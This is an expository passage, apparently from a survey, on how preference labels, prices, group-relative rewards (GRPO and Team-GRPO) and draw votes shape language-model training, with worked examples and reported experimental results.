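Defenders of majority rule can answer that two of the three judges do prefer B, and that reassigning their grades amounts to replacing them with other people. They can add that with two options and a majority vote, nobody gains by voting against their real preference, while judges who give grades can gain by exaggerating. If judge 3 lowers A's grade from 4 to 0, B wins by the average (3 to 2.67) and by the median (3 to 2). Balinski and Laraki agree that averages are easy to manipulate. In a figure-skating contest they analyzed, any one of the nine judges could have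 produced the exact order they wanted by changing their own scores. Manipulation is less of a worry with paid raters, who usually don't care which response wins.

*The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) criticizes majority judgment for ranking candidates by their median grade. In one example, 101 voters grade two candidates out of 20. Fifty give A 20 and B 11, fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. A's median is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins although 100 of the 101 voters strongly prefer A. Balinski and Laraki present majority judgment as an answer to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked whether an apathetic majority should be able to override a passionate minority. Laslier replies that voters may believe the method counts the intensity they express, but using the median prevents this.

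In another example, nine friends grade two restaurants, and A has the better median grade. Two latecomers then rate A Excellent and B only Very Good, yet their votes make B the winner. In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, Balinski and Laraki (2020) accept that such cases can arise in theory but consider them impossible in practice, and they prove that none can arise with three grades.

Averaging the scores avoids both of Laslier's results. Among the 101 voters, A averages 14.4 and B 5.5, and two latecomers who score A higher can only help A. But averaging requires a shared scale with equal steps, and Laslier doubts that all voters give a grade the same meaning. The objections therefore don't rule out measuring quality, but they limit it to scales that meet these requirements.

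### Winning often and losing badly

Language models make strength of preference matter in another way, because one policy answers many prompts. Suppose a developer compares a policy with a rival on ten prompts and knows how much better each response is. On nine prompts the policy's wording is slightly clearer, and it wins by 1. On the tenth it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and it loses by 50. Its win rate is 90 percent, but its average difference in value is

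(9 × 1 − 50) / 10 = −4.1.

The median difference is +1, so a developer who looked at the median would also choose the wrong policy. In this example, only the average shows that the rival is better.

If the developer could combine the policy's first nine responses with the rival's tenth, there would be no conflict, and comparisons would be enough to find the best response to every prompt. A conflict arises when improving the model on some prompts makes it worse on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) looked for such conflicts by tracking the loss on 100 held-out preference pairs during a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts ended higher than it began. Some of this may be ordinary failure to generalize, but it shows that training doesn't improve the model on every prompt together.

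Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons can't always settle these conflicts. Suppose a developer has consistent preferences over whole policies but can reach only some of them, such as those close to the starting model. No algorithm that uses only "better or worse" labels can pick the developer's favorite reachable policy in every case.

The proof uses only two policies and two prompts. Policy 1 gives the better answer about the medicine, and policy 2 gives the better answer about spelling. One developer values the first improvement at 50 and the second at 1, so they prefer policy 1. Another values them at 1 and 50, so they prefer policy 2. Both would label every pair of responses identically, so the algorithm receives the same data from both and returns the same policy, which is the wrong one for one of them.

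This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's win-rate theorem. They showed which scores a developer can justify from comparisons alone, and Whitfill and Slocum show that no such score always leads to the best policy.

One can infer the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Whitfill and Slocum object that raters may be nearly unanimous about both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, in which case the model would treat correcting either one as an equally large improvement. They add that most datasets compare any given pair only once, which isn't enough to show how often raters disagree about it. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling evidence from similar pairs, but it would still rate small and large improvements the same when raters agree equally about both.

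### Asking how much better

Graded labels such as "significantly better" record some of the strength of preference that binary labels omit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several improvised ways to use them, all of which rely on numbers chosen by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins that ran from 3 for the strongest of four grades to 0 for the weakest. The HelpSteer2 dataset team instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Others turned the grades into probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest.

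Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data. Let s be the difference between the two responses' rewards. The model learns a series of cutoffs c₁ < c₂ < …, one between each pair of neighboring grades, and assumes that

P(the label is grade k or lower) = σ(c_k − s).

A large difference in reward makes a high grade likely, and the cutoffs show how large it has to be. On new data, about 85 percent of the model's predictions were within one grade of the rater's label, though this is a lenient test.

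Graded labels don't guarantee a common unit across prompts. A rater can label both the correction of a spelling mistake and the correction of a medicine dose "significantly better". The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer a response, as Halpern and colleagues note, but it gives no obvious common unit either.

Whitfill and Slocum use money. Their labelers first pick the better response. They then state the highest price they would happily pay to receive it in place of the worse one. If w is the price of moving from response y to response y′, the reward model minimizes

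(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

The developer then trains the policy to maximize its average reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and prices that accurately measure value, this method always finds the best reachable policy. They also adapt direct preference optimization (DPO) to use prices, and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO).

### The experiments

Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The labelers estimated that naming a price made each judgment take 6 to 10 percent longer. No two labelers priced the same training pair, but on a small separate set their judgments agreed about 67 percent of the time.

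Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether a model could learn the prices. On new pairs, CDPO's predictions had 55.92 percent less squared error than ordinary DPO's. This shows that the prices were not merely random, but the test favors CDPO, which is trained to reduce that error, while DPO is trained without prices. The test also measures how well a model predicts what labelers say they would pay, which may differ from how helpful a response is.

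The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts. A labeler judged the responses to each prompt, put a price on the differences and then said which policy they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO favored the labeler's choice 90.27 percent of the time, compared with 83.29 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO matched the labeler's preference 44 times and DPO 16 times, counting ties in that preference as a match for both.

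The gain therefore comes from a net 28 cases out of 401. In most cases comparisons were enough, which is plausible with three prompts because a single loss changes the verdict only if it outweighs two wins. The result supports the claim that people's prices add up to their overall judgment. This support is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the setup and expanded the one that had given promising results.

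They next trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on simulated labels, treating a reward model's scores as the true preferences. CDPO used the exact difference between two responses' rewards, while DPO used only which was higher. CDPO reached an average reward 50 percent higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the labels contained no human error, and CDPO was trained on the same scores used to evaluate it.

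With the labelers' real prices, the differences were smaller.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the response that the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same test, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same test, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

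Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. As the theory predicts, the two methods get about the same number of pairs right, but CDPO does better on pairs with important differences and worse on those that differ in style. However, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and several are close to or below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

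The results also depend heavily on the penalty for straying from the starting model. On the first test, CDPO scored 65 percent and DPO 50 percent with a weaker penalty, but both scored 34 percent with a stronger one. Arena-Hard measures wins against GPT-4, and Whitfill and Slocum report that CDPO won almost 55 percent more of these contests than DPO. That is a difference of 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost more than 94 percent of the time. The experiments show that labels of preference strength can change a model's priorities in the intended direction, but they don't yet show that these labels improve a strong model.

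### A unit without a zero

Whitfill and Slocum's theory recovers strength of preference but not level. They prove that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all policies identically exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is one positive number for all prompts and b(x) can be a different number for each prompt x. The shared a is the common unit. The free b(x) means that no prompt has a fixed zero. The encyclopedia's condition for adding up people's gains has the same form, with people in place of prompts.

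In the sweater example, a labeler who prices responses accurately would pay 1 to replace the worse response with the better one in each pair. Adding 15 to the values of both harmful responses would change them from −7 and −8 to 8 and 7, but the labeler would still pay 1. So a developer could know exactly how much better the boiling wash is than the bleach without knowing that both ruin the sweater.

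The encyclopedia's head-count rule, which counts people below zero, has the opposite limitation. It would show that both responses leave the user worse off than no answer, but it can't distinguish a shrunken sweater from a dissolved one. Strength and level are therefore separate losses.

Prices can provide a zero point for measuring a response's value if the other response is equivalent to no answer. One of Whitfill and Slocum's examples comes close. A user asked about common data structures, and the worse response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeler's price of 6.34 for the full answer is therefore roughly its value compared with nothing.

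### Whether money measures value

The proof that prices lead to the best policy assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeler. An improvement priced at $5 is then worth five improvements priced at $1. This is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones. Someone who would pay $1 to fix a typo may consider avoiding a fatal dose a million times more important, but most people can't pay $1 million to avoid it.

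The labelers also didn't pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly, but those participants were pricing goods for themselves. The labelers priced answers to other people's questions, so the figures measure how important an improvement seemed to the labeler, not what it was worth to the user. In one version, the labels weren't prices at all, because labelers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

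Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation to make the five labelers comparable. They justify this with their result that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But that result covers a single constant for all prompts, while this procedure uses a different one for each labeler, and the labelers priced different pairs. If one labeler sees only trivial improvements and names prices of 1, 2 and 3 cents, and another sees only vital ones and names 1, 2 and 3 dollars, their labels are identical after the division. The procedure works if each labeler receives a similar mix of prompts and cares about them to a similar degree.

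### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A deeper objection is that no scale can compare what happens in two people's minds. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and Arrow held that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning". Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem in their theory by considering the preferences of only one person, the developer. The problem arises again when five labelers stand in for the developer, or when the developer wants to serve millions of users.

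Money doesn't provide a common scale for comparing benefits between users, because a rich user may pay more to avoid a typo than a poor user can pay to avoid a medical error. Sen adds that people convert income into well-being differently, so someone with an income above the poverty line who needs kidney dialysis can be worse off than a healthy person who earns less. Even a perfect scale would leave ethical choices open. An average ignores how gains and losses are spread among people, and Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that every feasible rule has some blind spot of this kind, even when both differences and levels of utility are comparable.

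Sen replies to Robbins that comparisons can be useful without being exact. We can safely say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though nobody can match their utilities one to one. The same reasoning applies if the ten prompts come from different users and we don't know how the tenth user's points compare with the others'. Nine users gain 1 point each and the tenth loses 50, so the total is negative as long as the tenth user's points are worth more than 9/50, or 18 percent, of everyone else's. The margin is narrower in the domination paradox, where A loses its lead in total value once judge 1's points are worth less than 40 percent of the other judges'.

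## The case for scoring responses by what they contribute jointly

Comparisons and prices both give a response a value that doesn't depend on what else the model produced. This leaves out externalities, the effects of one response on the value of the others in its group. These effects matter when a user reads several responses side by side, when a program tries several solutions and keeps the one that works, or when a developer wants a model's answers to many people to cover a range of views. Some researchers therefore want to score each response by what it adds to the group.

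### A shared part and a contest part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that any two-player game splits in exactly one way into a zero-sum game and a game in which both players get the same payoff. If the players receive a and b, then

shared part = (a + b)/2 for each player,

contest part = (a − b)/2 for one player and (b − a)/2 for the other.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they pick the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor moved to the airport, the vendors would make $600 and $80. The shared part would rise from 200 to 340, but the $1 vendor would lose $20 and fall much further behind. In Kalai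 and Kalai's solution, that vendor moves and the other pays them $160, which leaves the two with $440 and $240. This works only if the vendors can make a binding agreement.

In the sweater example, the shared part is the group average, which GRPO subtracts. It is 7.5 for the good pair and −7.5 for the bad pair. The contest parts are the advantages that remain, +0.5 and −0.5 in both pairs. The Bradley–Terry model also drops the shared part, because it uses only the difference between the two scores, which is twice the contest part.

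### When the contest part is enough

Losing the shared part does not by itself lead to a worse choice of response. Suppose response y is worth u(y), its partner y′ is worth u(y′), and neither affects the other. Because the choice of y can't change u(y′), maximizing the difference u(y) − u(y′) and maximizing the sum u(y) + u(y′) both mean choosing the y with the highest u(y).

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if a player who switches strategies while the others keep theirs gains or loses the same amount in both. A game in which each player's payoff depends only on their own choice is equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to a game of purely common interest. With two players and finitely many strategies, such a game nearly always has one strategy for each player that is best whatever the other does, so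 each player should choose the same strategy whether the game is treated as competitive or cooperative.

A response's own value differs from its joint contribution when responses affect each other. Suppose the user will read two responses about the sweater and the developer can choose one of them. Response X explains how to test a cleaner on a hidden seam, which also makes the advice in the other response safer to follow. X is worth 5 on its own and adds 5 to the value of the other response. Response Y leaves out the test, so it is worth 4 on its own and adds only 1 to the other response.

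| What the developer maximizes | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response's own value | 5 | 4 | X |
| The joint value | 10 | 5 | X |
| Own value minus the partner's | 0 | 3 | Y |

Y is worse on its own, for its partner and for the user, but it has the larger lead. A developer who scores responses by lead will therefore train the model to leave out the test.

### Spite and sabotage

Biologists call behavior spiteful when it reduces both the individual's own fitness and someone else's. W. D. Hamilton, who worked out how natural selection acts on social behavior, suggested in 1970 that spite could evolve in small populations. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain the reasoning. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors a trait when

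−C + R × B > 0,

where C is the cost to the individual, B is the effect on the recipient and R is how closely the two are related. A harmful trait has a negative B, so a costly one needs a negative R. In a population of N individuals, relatedness measured against the population as a whole, including the individual itself, comes to −1/(N − 1) between any individual and the rest.

An individual that switches from X to Y loses 1, and the others lose 4 in total, so the rule gives −1 + 4/(N − 1). This is positive when the population has fewer than five members. In a larger population, the harm is spread over too many rivals to outweigh the individual's own loss.

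Patel and colleagues argue that such behavior isn't really spiteful. Harming others at random reduces competition for the individual's offspring, and selection favors it only when this benefit outweighs the individual's own loss. The behavior is therefore selfish when measured by surviving offspring, although it looks spiteful if one counts only the immediate payoff. The same distinction applies to responses, since Y gives up reward but gains advantage, which is what training reinforces.

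The economist Mark Schaffer carried the idea into game theory. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the standard test of whether a strategy can survive to finite populations, in which success depends on doing better than the others. The result undermines a well-known argument that competition leaves only the firms that maximize profit. A firm with market power can give up some profit and still outlast its rivals if the move hurts them more, as Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*

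Spite is an advantage only in some games. *On the equivalence of Nash and evolutionary equilibrium in finite populations* (Hehenkamp, Possajennikov and Guse, 2010) gives conditions under which a strategy that survives by relative payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. These conditions cover games similar to constant-sum games and games in which each player has little influence. The preference game is constant-sum, so a policy can't reduce the total by beating its opponent. The danger arises when a reward could rise or fall for the whole group but the developer uses only the differences between its members.

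Firms face the same problem when they pay for rank. Edward Lazear, who had helped make the case for such pay in 1981, returned to it eight years later. According to Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, rewards based on relative comparison encourage uncooperative behavior, and a firm can reduce it by narrowing the gap between high and low pay. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, describe the incentive with a simple model in which a worker's expected payoff is

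the losers' prize + (chance of winning × extra prize for the winner) − the cost of effort and sabotage.

The chances of winning add up to 1, so a worker gains as much from lowering a rival's chance as from raising their own by the same amount. Direct evidence from workplaces is scarce because people rarely record sabotage, so the survey relies mainly on laboratory experiments and sports, along with a study of Australian employees who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance.

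Lazear's remedy of narrowing the pay gap doesn't carry over to GRPO. The equivalent would be to shrink every advantage by the same factor, which makes each training step smaller but leaves its direction unchanged, so Y would still beat X.

### The weight GRPO gives to effects on others

Developers increasingly use rewards that depend on the whole group of responses. DARLING, for example, multiplies the quality of each response by its average distance in meaning from the others, to stop a model from giving everyone the same answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (November 2026) that GRPO reverses the sign of the effects such rewards are meant to encourage.

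They consider a group of K responses drawn independently from the policy. The reward of each may depend on all the others, as long as it doesn't depend on their order. Two averages describe what a response y does:

own(y) = the expected reward of y itself,

ext(y) = the expected total reward of the other K − 1 responses when y is in the group.

Training makes each response more or less likely according to the credit it receives. If the developer wants the highest average reward for the group, the right credit is own(y) + ext(y). Gao and colleagues write the general case as

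own(y) + α × ext(y),

where α is the weight on the effect on others. REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't subtract the group's average, has α = 0. GRPO has

α = −1/(K − 1).

The negative weight on ext(y) comes from subtracting the group average. A response's reward minus that average equals (K − 1)/K times the difference between its reward and the average reward of the others. The response changes the others' average by ext(y)/(K − 1) in expectation, so subtracting that average gives own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). The factor (K − 1)/K affects only the size of the step.

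This is Hamilton's coefficient with the group in place of the population. If X and Y have the total effects on others given above, GRPO favors Y in groups of two, three and four, scores them equally in groups of five, and favors X in larger groups. Gao and colleagues describe GRPO as a zero-sum tournament in which each response is scored by its lead over the average of its groupmates. As K grows, α approaches 0, so GRPO with a large group is close to REINFORCE, but no group size gives α = 1.

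If a program marks each answer right or wrong independently, no response can change another's reward, so ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out of the expected update. The result is therefore no reason to doubt most GRPO training on mathematics and code. GRPO doesn't harmfully distort rewards for winning comparisons within the group either. Their total is fixed, so the group's average reward is constant, and GRPO only gives them K/(K − 1) times their usual weight.

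A developer might also object to α = 1 and prefer to score each response on its own reward, with the other responses held fixed. Gao and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal and give an unbiased method for it. But they point out that no designer would want to penalize a response for raising its groupmates' rewards, which is what a negative α does. In the example of X and Y, α = 0 is enough to favor X.

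### What happens to a diversity bonus

Suppose two responses each earn a bonus for being different from one another. The bonus is part of the own value of each, and it is also part of each one's effect on the other. The correct credit therefore counts it twice, with a weight of 1 + 1 = 2. GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(K − 1), so the share that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

| Group size | Share of the bonus that GRPO keeps | Multiplier that would restore it |
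|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 7/3 |

The share stays below one half no matter how large the group is. If a bonus depends on three responses at a time, GRPO keeps less than a third.

Groups of two show why. Let a response of quality q earn q × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the two responses differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different responses of quality 0.8 earn 2.4 each, and two copies of the same one earn 0.8 each. In both cases GRPO subtracts an average equal to the rewards, leaving advantages of zero. When the qualities differ, the advantage of the better response is

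½ × (difference in quality) × (1 + 2d).

The distance between the responses then only magnifies their difference in quality, so a larger diversity bonus makes the model concentrate faster on its best answer.

Under Kalai and Kalai's split, what y earns from appearing beside y′ has a part that both responses receive equally and a part that one gains at the other's expense. The true gradient of the group's average reward contains only the shared part of these interactions. With two responses, GRPO drops the shared part and keeps only the competitive part.

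The multipliers in the table work when both members of a pair receive the same bonus. They generally fail for rewards like DARLING's, in which a high-quality response earns more from a given distance than a low-quality one. Gao and colleagues calculated that, for a reward of this kind, GRPO with the best possible bonus adjustment could reach 11 percent of the correct method's group reward with two responses, 89 percent with four and 96 percent with eight. Careful tuning may therefore be good enough for larger groups.

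### Crediting a response for what it adds

Their correction, Team-GRPO, replaces the advantage with

A_k = R(group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without response k),

where R is the total reward, calculated each time as if the remaining responses were the whole group. This equals K times the change in the group's average reward when response k joins. The part that Team-GRPO subtracts doesn't depend on response k, so it reduces noise without changing the expected direction of training.

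Suppose two of three responses to the Sunday question recommend the same hike and the third recommends a book. The hike has a quality of 10 and the book 4. Each response also gets a bonus of 10 times the share of the other responses that differ from it. The two hikes then earn 15 each and the book earns 14, for an average of 14.67. GRPO gives each hike an advantage of +0.33 and the book −0.67, so it trains the model to recommend the hike more often.

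Without the book, the two hikes would earn 10 each. The book therefore raises the average by 4.67, and its Team-GRPO advantage is +14. Without one of the hikes, the remaining responses would earn 20 and 14, averaging 17, so each hike lowers the average by 2.33 and gets an advantage of −7. Team-GRPO makes the book more likely, even though its reward is the lowest of the three.

In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the remaining response's diversity bonus is undefined. In this case, Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate of the pair's total reward, based on the remaining response and the rest of the batch. The method needs only some extra arithmetic when rewards are built from pairwise distances, but it needs K more judgments per group when a language model judges the group as a whole. Its updates are also noisier. In exact calculations with four or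 more responses, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of a standard group-relative method.

### Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues first trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose one of four options by letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response earned a bonus equal to the share of other responses in its group that gave a different answer.

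| Training method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| REINFORCE, K = 2 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the differences between predicted and actual probabilities added up to at most 0.018. This confirms that training a real model this way produces probabilities close to those the theory predicts. The result is useful only if the developer wanted that much diversity.

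GlobalOpinionQA provides a clearer target, the distribution of answers to survey questions in each of many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and its answers across many samples were supposed to match that country's distribution. Each response's reward was twice the share of people in the country who gave its answer, minus the share of other responses in its group with the same answer. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's shares and the country's. If a country splits 60 to 40 and the model always gives the majority answer, the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

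On 510 questions that the model had not trained on, its error before training was 0.197. Training changed it as follows.

| Training method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | Same expected update | Same expected update |
| Poly-EPO | Needs more than two | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Training with GRPO on pairs of responses made the model much worse than it was before training. Both responses in a pair receive the same penalty for agreeing, so the penalty cancels out and their scores differ only by how popular each answer is. The model learned to give the majority answer, and on 97 percent of the test items, at least 90 percent of its samples agreed.

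Team-GRPO did about as well as Poly-EPO, an earlier method that scores whole sets of responses, wherever both could run. This shows that the gain comes from the weight on externalities and not from anything specific to Team-GRPO. The penalty is also symmetric, so with four responses per question a developer could have corrected GRPO by tripling the penalty, but with two responses no adjustment of the penalty can correct it.

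The last test used NoveltyBench, which collects ten responses to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are distinct. It also calculates a utility by adding up the quality of the new ones, with less weight on later responses. The training reward was quality multiplied by a bonus for distance, as in DARLING.

| Model | Distinct responses | Utility of the set | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
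| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When Gao and colleagues doubled the diversity bonus in groups of two, the number of distinct responses fell from 3.19 to 2.65 with GRPO but rose from 4.01 to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. These figures come from only a few training runs per setting, but a separate language model judge also scored Team-GRPO higher on set utility at both group sizes.

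The last column matters to anyone who asks a question only once. GRPO's first response was better than Team-GRPO's at both group sizes, because GRPO had concentrated on its best answer. Asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, Team-GRPO named six different phones across ten samples. A parent who reads one response gets no benefit from the other nine. Joint scoring helps when somebody uses the whole set of responses, or when the developer cares about the model's responses across many users.

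Team-GRPO can also correct only for effects the reward already measures. If a reward model scores each response in isolation, it gives a warning about bleach no credit for making the response beside it safer, and the corrected advantage won't add that credit. The developer first needs a rater or program that scores the responses together.

### Offering several responses at once

One way to judge responses together is to show the user several and let them pick. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that offers a set of k responses while a rival offers one. The set wins if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's.

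Suppose 51 users in 100 prefer a brief answer and 49 prefer a detailed one. The Nash policy always gives a brief answer, even when sampled ten times, so 49 users would still prefer a rival that offers one detailed answer. A menu with one answer of each kind would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prove that for any win rate above one half, however close to one half, there is a population in which the Nash policy can't guarantee more than that rate with any number of samples.

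They also prove that a better policy exists. For menus of k responses, they set up a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits a policy that gives one response, and earns the probability that the user strictly prefers its response to all the others. In equilibrium, every player can use the same policy. Among k + 1 independent draws from one policy, each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the user's strict favorite. No player can do better by switching to another policy, so no rival beats a menu of k draws more often than that. The menu therefore wins at least

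k/(k + 1)

of the time, which is two thirds for two responses and 90 percent for nine. No method can guarantee more in general.

With k = 2 and the 100 users above, the equilibrium policy gives the brief answer about 50.5 percent of the time. A rival with a detailed answer wins only if the user wants detail and both samples are brief, which happens with probability 0.49 × 0.505², or about 12.5 percent. The menu of two samples therefore wins about 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two samples from the Nash policy.

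The players in this game still compete, and at most one of them can have the user's strict favorite. But a response earns something only if adding it to the others would give the user a better option, so its score measures what it contributes. This scoring rule makes the difference, not the number of players. Cai and Zheng note that if each player instead earns its average head-to-head win rate against the others, the ordinary Nash policy is again an equilibrium.

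A menu can have a high win rate without containing a good option. For example, a menu of the boiling wash and the bleach would never lose to a rival limited to the same two responses.

The best policy also depends on how many responses the user will see. If a developer trains for menus of k responses but shows only ℓ < k, Cai and Zheng guarantee a win rate of at least ℓ/(k + 1). A policy trained for nine responses is therefore guaranteed only a 10 percent win rate when the user sees one, while the Nash policy is guaranteed 50 percent. Self-play is also harder to justify in the larger game, since there is no general proof that it reaches the equilibrium when k is more than 1.

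## Pairs of responses that are both good or both bad

Two responses to the same prompt are often both good or both bad. This is most likely when the question is very easy or too hard for both models. In these cases, the preference label shows at most which response was slightly better.

### Why more votes don't reveal the level

Bradley–Terry predictions stay the same when every response to a prompt x gains the same number of points, b(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt:

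σ([r(x, y) + b(x)] − [r(x, y′) + b(x)]) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

The original and the shifted scores therefore give every possible set of labels the same probability, however large the set.

Suppose a developer thinks two sweater responses are equally likely to be worth 8 and 7 or −7 and −8. Of 1,000 raters, 731 then choose the better response. This result is equally likely under both hypotheses, because the responses differ by one point in each, so the odds are still even, and a million more votes wouldn't change them. Comparing more responses to the same prompt doesn't help either, since comparing ten can establish nine differences in value but not where zero lies.

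A tie button doesn't solve the problem if raters use it only for responses that seem about equal. In an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a response wins only if it seems better by more than some threshold η. With d as the difference between the scores,

P(y wins) = σ(d − η), P(y′ wins) = σ(−d − η), P(tie) = the remainder.

If η is 1, the better sweater response wins 50 percent of the time, loses 12 percent and ties 38 percent. These figures are the same for the good pair and the bad pair, because the formula still contains only the difference.

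### What draws record

Public leaderboards treat a draw much as chess does. In the Elo system, a model with a 76 percent chance of winning loses points for a draw, and its opponent gains the same number. The ratings move closer together whether both answers were excellent or both were useless.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw means the models are equally good. They used 106,000 text battles from Chatbot Arena, 24,000 battles between search systems and 30,000 between models that interpret images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of each dataset. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them, and then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

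Ignoring draws improved the predictions, including predictions of draws, by an average of 0.5 to 3 percent (relative) across four rating systems. On the search battles, for example, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry ratings rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Elo, the weakest of the four, gained the most. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come merely from using less data.

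GPT-4.1 also rated 3,000 of the text queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference to the chance of a draw. Tang and colleagues suggest that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that two models are likely to give the same answer when a question has only one right answer.

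*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) offers contrary evidence from pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent over all these pairs but 21.1 percent among the closely matched ones. The paper measures closeness by how the two models did against each other, whereas Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, which may hide how two particular models compare. Neither study establishes what a single draw means. Even if every draw meant that two models were equal, they could be equally good or equally bad.

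Tang and colleagues also give all draws the same label. Their explanation fits easy questions that both models get right, but models also draw when both fail a hard question.

### Votes that both answers are bad

Since April 2023, Chatbot Arena has given voters four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. About 17 percent of those votes were "both are bad".

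They assume that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some threshold t:

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < t,

where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two answers as the voter sees them. With a threshold of 0, this button separates the two sweater pairs. Any other vote is informative too, because it implies that at least one answer was acceptable. It doesn't show whether the losing answer was. A later section takes up how to model the choice to reject every response.

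Voters set their own threshold for calling a response bad, and that threshold changes over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Across the whole platform, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of the total in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, although Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the later month would score 78 percent against one from the earlier month. The rejection rate alone does not show this improvement, nor does the ranking show the voters' growing dissatisfaction.

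The rating systems that Tang and colleagues tested have only one kind of draw, so they don't distinguish between two good responses and two bad ones. A platform can therefore collect evidence about how good the responses are and lose it when it calculates the ratings.

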